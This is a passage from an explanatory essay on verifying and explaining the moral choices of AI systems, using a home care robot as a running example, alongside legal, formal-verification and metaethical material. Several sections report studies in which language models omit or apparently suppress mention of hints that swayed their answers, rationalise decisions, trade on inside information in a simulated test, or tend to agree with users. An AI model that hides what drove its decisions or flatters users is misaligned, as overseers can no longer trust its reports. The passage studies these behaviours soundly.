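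They also admit that reasons drawn from principles can be the wrong ones to give. Someone who visits a friend in hospital should be able to say that they care about the friend, rather than that the visit causes no harm. Finding the reasons can also be slow. It took several minutes on a desktop computer for a more complex principle, about harms that an agent foresees but doesn't intend.

The bigger obstacle for a general agent is the model of the situation. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that people have to build this model in advance, and that the agent can't revise it after learning something new or entering a new environment.

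A user of the Andersons' robot can't easily tell how its learned principle was used to rank actions. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) therefore recasts the choice between actions, such as charging the battery or warning the patient, as competing arguments. The arguments connect each action to its effects on the duties and to the conditions of the principle.

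### Do a language model's stated reasons drive its answers?

Language models produce far more fluent explanations than HERA does. Many generate written reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

A common way to test faithfulness is to ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

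Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The study used 498 questions, mostly on academic subjects, and six kinds of hint, with 41,832 runs in total. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint was the user's own opinion, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. A care robot that gave in to a forceful relative might similarly leave the relative's pressure out of its stated reasons.

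Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are what Annie would normally hear. Young infers that the models recognise the influence of hints and suppress any mention of it in their answers. That may be right, but the gap could also arise because final answers are shorter and leave out a lot. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

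These questions weren't moral ones, but in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested models on 640 dilemmas about whom to save in an unavoidable crash. The models came from several families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In one version the model reasoned before deciding, and in the other it gave its reasons afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the reasons into types, and its labels agreed fairly well with human ones.

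Models that reasoned first appealed more to duties and fairness than to consequences, while models that decided first appealed more to consequences when they explained themselves. This looks like rationalisation, in which a model decides on one basis and defends the decision on another. But the reasoning-first and decision-first answers came from separate runs, and a model that has to answer at once may really decide by consequences, which would make its explanation accurate. To demonstrate rationalisation, researchers would have to find out what drove the immediate decisions.

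*RFEval* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers insert reasoning that supports a different conclusion and check whether the model's later reasoning or answer changes. If neither does, the inserted reasoning had no detectable influence. To count as faithful, the model's output must also be consistent in its position throughout.

Some evidence suggests that moral reasoning influences what models do. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models whose actions depart from their own moral judgments. When researchers asked Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3 to think about what was at stake before acting, the models' choices moved back towards those judgments, and did so more than after a non-moral task of the same length. The result for OLMo-3 is less reliable. It finished its reasoning within the word limit in only 8% of runs, so the researchers usually cut it off and forced an answer.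 When the limit was four times as long, its decision changed in 4 of the 16 scenarios.

A model's written reasoning can influence its decision and still leave out something else that influenced it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that chains of thought tend to be faithful when a model needs them to do the task, but that models also often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Chains of thought may often be less faithful on moral questions, since a model can answer "yes" or "no" without working anything out.

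### Explanation or justification?

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people affected by an automated decision are owed a justification, and that explaining how the system made the decision is usually irrelevant. Popular explanation tools approximate a complex model with a simple one fitted around a single case. The simple model may show that a higher income would have got Steve a loan, but Stacey's case would need a different simple model. Babic and colleagues regard these explanations as rationalisations.

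They add that we often trust what we don't understand. For example, we take paracetamol although nobody fully knows how it works. Appeal judges also review the reasons a trial judge gave, without trying to discover what really led the judge to the decision.

Their main example is Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A description of the calculation wouldn't tell him whether his place was fair. He needs moral reasons, such as that others are sicker or more likely to benefit, and that his race played no part.

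This is persuasive about what Tom wants to know. But a good argument for his place in the queue can't establish whether his race helped cause the decision. The same difficulty affects their example of a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm that penalises patients who drive red sports cars. The example is meant to show that understanding a system needn't make us trust it. That's true, but we would discover the penalty by understanding the algorithm.

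Justifying one decision is also weak evidence that the next will be right. Suppose Annie was in real danger for a reason the robot didn't know about. Messaging her daughter was then arguably justified, but the robot will still misread the next packet. Babic and colleagues require a system to be reliable as well as justifiable, but someone has to establish its reliability separately. They also think people should normally supply the justifications, so they would drop the requirement that a moral machine justify itself.

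In *Minimum levels of interpretability for artificial moral agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2024) say that guarantees about behaviour are enough for a single-purpose agent, but that a general-purpose agent should also provide an account of its reasoning that people can follow step by step. The best argument for requiring this account is that nobody can test a general agent on every situation it will meet. Vijayaraghavan and Badea add that a large model's performance on a particular task can change abruptly as the model grows.

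The systems that most need such an account are the least able to provide one. Vijayaraghavan and Badea discuss chains of thought as a promising approach, but Young's results show that these can omit factors that affected the decision. The breadth of a system's purpose is also an imperfect guide to its risk. A machine that only sets morphine doses may need closer scrutiny than a general assistant that recommends films. Vijayaraghavan and Badea could accept this, because they also want stronger requirements for agents with more power.

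Speith (2024) argues in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability* that explanations strengthen the case for building moral machines at all. Companies will deploy more machines anyway, so a machine that behaves even slightly better is an improvement. If it can also explain itself, developers can find defects in its moral reasoning, and people can assign responsibility and regain control. HERA supports the point about defects, since its explanation exposes a doubtful assumption about refraining.

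These benefits depend on accurate, timely explanations. A fluent but unfaithful explanation could lead people to trust a robot that they should switch off, and an explanation that comes after Annie's daughter has received the message can't make her forget it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could also reply that a machine doesn't need moral reasoning to keep excellent records.

A good justification may satisfy Annie, but the people who decide whether her robot can stay in service also need to know what caused its decision.

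### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers both records and explanations. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For most systems, the article doesn't specify what each entry must contain. A log could therefore comply without listing the options a robot rejected or the priority it used.

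Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

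This right covers only uses on a list in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. A home care robot isn't on the list as such. It could still be high-risk as a medical device if the law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, but Annie would then benefit from Article 12, not Article 86.

Both articles were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 12. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86, which is in a different chapter, keeps its original date. But it depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

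Data protection law already provides a related right. A phone company turned down a customer after an automated credit check, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Even a good justification wouldn't meet that standard if someone composed it afterwards.

### Are modular agents easier to trace?

Annie's record has separate entries for health, autonomy and privacy because separate modules produced them, and the robot's arbitration rule used only those entries. We can therefore be confident that those entries determined the decision. A single language model could fill in the same table for the same decision, but we could not be confident that its entries had determined what it decided.

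Modular agents don't always keep this advantage. If the health module is a neural network, the record may contain its score of 0.82 but not how the network produced it. And every module's entry can be correct when the harm comes from an interaction, as with the two disclosures that together revealed Annie's illness to her neighbour.

An opaque arbitration step is a more serious problem. If a language model reads the modules' findings and picks the action, the record contains the exact findings and the chosen action, but it doesn't reliably show why one finding took priority over another. The engineer can still test whether a finding mattered by removing it and replaying the case. If the robot keeps the secret when the health finding is removed, that finding was necessary for the robot to send the message.

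Removing findings one at a time isn't enough, because two of them may each have been sufficient for the model's choice, and then removing either one alone changes nothing. Testing every combination takes 2³ = 8 replays for three modules and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten. Libert and colleagues found that rewording alone can reverse a model's choice, so each combination might need a hundred replays with different wordings, or 102,400 in all for ten modules. Even then, the engineer would know only how the model handles this one case, which is much less useful than a rule that also covers the next case.

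The arbitrating model may also bypass the modules. If it can read the whole conversation with Annie, it may act on a remark that no module reported. Designers can prevent this by showing it only the modules' findings, but then it can't take account of anything they missed. Making the robot's decisions easier to trace could therefore make them worse, especially when moral considerations interact.

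An explicit ranking, like the one in Dargasz's reason-based agent, gives the engineer a definite priority to record. Language models can still help a robot with such a ranking understand Annie and talk to her. When the ranking doesn't cover a conflict, the record should show that no rule settled it, so that nobody later mistakes a random choice for the care company's policy.

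## How could anyone check that a machine's moral choice is the best one?

An engineer can use a good decision record to reconstruct why Annie's robot messaged her daughter. An inspector deciding whether to approve the robot has the harder task of judging whether messaging the daughter was the best thing to do.

### Proving that an aircraft follows its ranking

Formal verification offers the firmest guarantee. It proves mathematically that a system meets a specification in every situation the specification covers. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied it to Ethan, a program that controls a pilotless aircraft.

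In normal flight, Ethan follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If it runs out of such plans, or they aren't working, a separate planner suggests others and lists the ethical concerns each one might violate. The designers have ranked these concerns by seriousness. To compare two plans, Ethan ignores the concerns they share and looks at the most serious one left. The plan that violates it loses. (If the most serious ones are equally bad, the plan with fewer violations wins.)

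In one case, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. Both sides of the runway have lights, and an airport worker has strayed onto the right side.

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with rank (4 is the most serious) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), people (3) |
| Go straight on | Manned aircraft (4) |

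Ethan turns left.

The researchers then used a model checker, which works through every possible run of a program in a simplified world. They tested a case where an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The aircraft could appear or vanish at any point, and each evasive plan could succeed or fail. For each property, the checker explored 54 states in under half a minute. It proved that whenever Ethan's plan violates a concern, every plan Ethan hasn't yet tried violates one at least as serious.

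This property is slightly weaker than proof that Ethan picks the best plan. In another case, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land on an empty road or in a field with power lines. Both put critical infrastructure at risk, but the field also has objects on the ground, so Ethan chooses the road. An agent that chose the field would also satisfy the property, because landing on the road involves an equally serious violation. Dennis and colleagues note that proving further properties of this kind can show that Ethan picks the best plan. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) reports a proof that the agent picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

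Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* lists other checks from the project. In one, the researchers varied the available plans and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if no field was available. In another, they gave the aircraft unnamed plans with every combination of violations.

All these proofs show only that a choice is best according to the given ranking. In the printed program for the brake failure, the ranks run the opposite way from those in the text, presumably by mistake, so damage to the aircraft itself is the most serious concern and hitting a manned aircraft the least. With those ranks, Ethan would drive straight at the other aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had chosen the most ethical plan.

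The proofs also depend on a model of the world. "Available" means that the planner suggested the plan, and in the prototype the researchers wrote these suggestions by hand for each case. Ethan checks only whether a plan risks violating a concern, not how likely the violation is, so it would choose a plan certain to destroy the runway lights over one with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone. The designers assumed that they knew every context the aircraft could be in and that it would be in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap, Ethan may have no ranking for a pair of concerns. A general agent would meet both unknown and overlapping contexts.

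A proof can at least make its assumptions explicit. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) studied a robot that tries to stop people from falling into a hole. They showed that nobody falls in if the robot can always find a safe path to anyone it believes is in danger. An inspector can then ask how often that condition holds.

### The house that would not evacuate

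Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that designers can't adequately defend a ranking just by having the people it affects approve it.

They had worked on a smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. The home could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. Getting everyone to safety was worth +10, and keeping the lights on was worth −1 because it used electricity. In a fire at night, people could leave only if they could see, so the home should have done both, for a total of 9. But the lights were a bad effect used as a means of escape, so the program ruled out the evacuation.

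Someone could have approved every number and rule in this system without noticing the problem. The developers couldn't agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of having the lights on, rather than as part of the means of escape.

They recommend two kinds of check. One establishes that the program applies its theory correctly, as the smart home did. The other tests whether the theory gives the right answer in particular scenarios, such as whether the home always evacuates people in a fire. A model checker can test that requirement in any circumstances in the model, such as day or night, which covers far more than a few test cases. But people still have to think of the requirement and get it right. Later systems that *Formal Raising* (2026) reviews, including a drone that classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden,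 also need someone to supply the moral specification.

A mathematical proof is easier to check than a moral choice. Software such as Lean can check a proof line by line, and anyone who understands the theorem can then accept it without following the proof. Proofs need premises, as moral arguments do, but mathematicians mostly accept the same axioms, and they can state a disputed one as a condition of the theorem.

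Software can check a moral argument in the same way. If a promise outranks any risk to health, and the robot promised Annie to stay silent, it should stay silent. If serious risks outrank promises, and the risk is serious, the robot should tell her daughter. Both arguments are valid, so both pass. People who disagree about Annie mostly disagree about the premises, which the software can't settle. Checking the logic is still worthwhile because people can misjudge what their own premises imply, as the designers of the smart home did.

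### Asking people

Another check is to compare the machine's verdicts with people's, as the Andersons did when they tested GenEth against five ethicists. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, where 1 is the maximum. But verdicts can differ even when the correlation is perfect. Suppose people rate three actions at −3, −1 and 2, where negative means wrong, and a machine rates them at −1, 1 and 4. The correlation is exactly 1, yet the machine rates the second action as right while people rate it as wrong.

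If a machine's moral verdicts matched people's, that would show only that it shares their opinions, which can be wrong, as when whole societies approved of slavery. Agreement is better evidence when the people judging know the facts, have thought carefully and have nothing to gain. But a machine that finds better actions than people do must sometimes disagree with them, and if we scored it by agreement, we would count each improvement as an error.

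In 2000, Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral Turing test, in which judges try to distinguish a machine's moral answers from a person's. A machine could fail by giving noticeably better answers, so they also suggested a comparative version, in which judges decide whose answers are more moral.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions on 286 American adults. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best answer from a class of 68 philosophy undergraduates.

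At first the participants didn't know that a machine was involved. They compared the passages on ten qualities, and the researchers scored each quality from −10 (the participant preferred GPT-4 in every pair) to +10 (the participant preferred the student every time). The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality, −1 for virtue and for trustworthiness, and 0 for compassion. GPT-4 passed this comparative test because participants preferred it on most qualities, though usually not by much. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair. GPT-4 failed the original test because participants identified the chatbot's passage between 58% and 82% of the time, depending on the act.

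Participants most often mentioned word choice and length as differences between the passages. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to style. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes another study, in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above an expert ethicist's.

People's judgments of moral advice also depend on who they think wrote it. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants identified the source of moral justifications more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and they agreed more with justifications they believed were human, regardless of who wrote them. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred GPT-4's advice in 27% of dilemmas at first and in 47% after seeing how good it was. When the researchers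 hid the source, the figure was 53.7%.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model might easily pass the original test, but that would be little evidence that it chooses well. Aharoni and colleagues asked only for an explanation of why an act was or wasn't wrong, so no one had to choose among possible actions. A machine that defends a bad choice eloquently could do very well on a test like this.

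### Tests that need no answer key

An inspector can also look for faults that hardly any moral view would excuse. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". An inspector can detect this fault without knowing which answer was right.

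The consistency tests by Libert and colleagues work on this principle. They multiply four measures together and take the fourth root, so a model that fails completely on one measure scores zero overall. Someone still has to make a few moral assumptions to decide which changes are irrelevant. Rewording a case is a safe choice, but replacing Annie's daughter with her son might matter if Annie has good reason to distrust him.

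A machine can be consistently wrong. When the customer asked about personal data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's instruction to withhold them in 85–90% of runs. These opposite policies received the two highest scores in that scenario, but unless they are equally good, at least one of them isn't the best.

The results also apply only to the settings the researchers tested. In a separate experiment with a simulated stock trader, Libert and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. DeepSeek V3.1 traded on inside information in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. An inspector who tested the model at only one of these temperatures would have learned little about how it behaves at the other.

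Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested whether a model's justification survives challenge. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model gives a verdict on a dilemma, with its reasons.
2. A second model identifies the type of argument and asks the standard critical questions for that type. If Annie's robot argued that telling her daughter would cause a quarrel, the questions might be how likely a quarrel is and what good telling her would do.
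3. The first model answers.
4. Two judges, which are also models, score whether its claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the verdict.

The researchers ran this test on nine models and 200 dilemmas. The judges found at least one failure in 18.2% of the defences they scored, with rates ranging from 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those two models were also the judges. They agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people decided the remaining cases. Models rarely contradicted themselves. More often, they weakened their claims under questioning, which Henselmans and colleagues accept can be the right response to someone affected by the decision. A robot might therefore lose marks for telling Annie, "You're right, I should have asked you first."

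Of the nine models that took both sets of tests, GPT-5.4 defended its verdicts best but had the lowest average for consistency. It seems able to defend a verdict well even when a different wording would have led it to the opposite one. If a model can defend either verdict under questioning, a good defense doesn't show that the verdict is the best one.

### When separate modules agree

People trust a measurement more when several instruments agree. Suppose three modules from different teams each answer the same yes-or-no moral question correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8%. A unanimous answer is therefore right with a probability of

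0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 98.5%

Now suppose the teams used much of the same training data, and that this data misleads all three modules in the same 10% of cases. Each module is still right 80% of the time, but a unanimous answer is now right only about 86% of the time. Adding more modules trained on the same data wouldn't correct the shared mistakes. To calculate any of this for real modules, we would also need to know how often each is right, which we can't find out without the answer key we lack.

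Wasson and colleagues give reason for caution about apparent agreement. The average ranking that four of their models seemed to share had the same top and bottom items as most people's rankings in an earlier study. This could be independent confirmation, or the models might be reproducing a pattern in the human writing they were trained on. The agreement was also fragile. In one set of choices, reversing the order of the options moved physical harm from the top of Grok's ranking to second from the bottom.

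Agreement between modules with different moral theories is more informative in one respect, because if a utilitarian module and a Kantian module both recommend silence, we don't have to decide which theory is right. But the modules may still share a factual error. When the label reader mistook 5 mg for 50 mg, every module that used the dose would have overestimated the danger to Annie.

Dennis outlines a design by Cardoso and colleagues in which separate reasoners for safety, privacy and dignity report to an arbiter. If all three accept an action, they have found no conflict, but their agreement doesn't confirm any one reasoner's answer, because each assesses the action against a different value.

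### What "verified as optimal" would mean

An inspector would have to verify different things depending on what makes an action best. That question belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) considers how several of the main metaethical theories might apply to AI.

Moral realists hold that some actions are right whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, verifying that the robot's choice is optimal means showing that it fits the moral facts. Agreement, consistency and a good defence are at most indirect evidence of that, so a choice could pass every test and still be wrong. Scientists also rely on indirect evidence, but they can compare a theory's predictions with measurements, and it is unclear what the moral equivalent of a measurement would be.

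Constructivists hold that moral truths are what a suitable procedure produces. For example, according to T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. An inspector would then have to show that the procedure would produce the robot's choice, and surviving objections comes close to being what makes that choice right. It also matters who raises the objections. Henselmans and colleagues contrast a recent proposal, in which an AI system anticipates the objections of the people it affects, with Jürgen Habermas's view that those people must actually take part. Annie's robot could predict her objections under the proposal, but it would have to ask her under Habermas's view.

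Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of the kind realists believe in. Error theorists think people who make moral claims are trying to state such facts and always fail, so no action is morally best and the inspector has nothing to verify. Non-cognitivists think calling an action best expresses an attitude, such as approval, rather than describing the action. An inspector who agreed with them could check the robot's facts and logic, but would also be expressing approval of the standard by certifying the robot's choice as best.

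Relativists think an action can be best only by the standards of some person or society, so any certificate that a machine's choice is best would have to specify whose standards it used. Lu regards the ethics of today's AI systems as an extension of their designers' ethics. If a machine ever worked out and revised its own moral principles, relativists would also have to decide whether to judge its choices by its standards or ours.

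People in all these camps could accept a more modest certificate: "Under version 3 of the ranking, and given these facts, none of the listed options is better." Even an error theorist can agree with that, because it doesn't imply that anyone ought to follow version 3.

### Should people defer to a machine they can't follow?

Suppose a future robot with an excellent record advises Annie's nurse to keep her secret, for a reason the nurse can't understand even after the robot explains it. Philosophers discuss similar cases of *moral testimony*, which means accepting a moral claim on someone else's word.

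Alison Hills argues that we should aim for moral understanding, which includes grasping why an action is right or wrong. Someone who stops eating meat only because a reliable friend says eating it is wrong may know that it is wrong. But they can't explain why or apply the reason to a new case, and they didn't stop for the reasons that make it wrong. Similarly, a nurse who kept the secret only because the robot said to would be no better prepared for the next patient.

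David Enoch defends deference by appealing to moral risk. If the robot is right in 95% of hard cases and the nurse in 80%, relying on her own judgment means 15 more mistakes per hundred cases, and her patients bear the consequences. Her wish to work things out for herself doesn't seem to justify that. Paulina Sliwa adds that people often take moral advice sensibly, for example when they know that their own interests may bias them. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the hope that machines will advise more consistently and impartially than people, and the objection that they should help users reflect instead of deciding for them. The results of Libert and colleagues suggest that we can't assume this consistency.

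Enoch's argument works only if the nurse can know that the robot is more reliable than she is. Sarah McGrath points out that we can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but we have no such independent check on a supposed moral expert. The nurse can compare the robot's advice with her own judgment, but this comparison supports the robot only where she already agrees with it.

She could instead count the times she disagreed at first and later came to think the robot was right. This is better evidence, though a persuasive machine could produce the same record without being right. Henselmans and colleagues cite research in which leading AI systems were more persuasive than expert human debaters. The record is therefore stronger evidence if she changed her mind after seeing how things turned out for her patients than if she changed it while talking to the robot.

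Regularly deferring to a machine could do harm even if each decision to defer were reasonable. In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) warns that people who outsource moral judgment may shift responsibility to the machine and lose the habit of thinking critically. He adds that people need some resistance to develop their judgment, but chatbots tend to agree with their users. Users may also adopt a system's moral leanings without noticing, and he cites evidence that recent versions of ChatGPT lean towards utilitarian answers.

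The nurse also has to consider whether she can undo what the robot advises. If it advises her to keep the secret and the missed dose isn't urgent, she can wait, talk to Annie or a colleague, and still tell the daughter tomorrow. If it advises her to tell the daughter immediately, she needs to trust it much more, because the daughter can't unlearn the secret.
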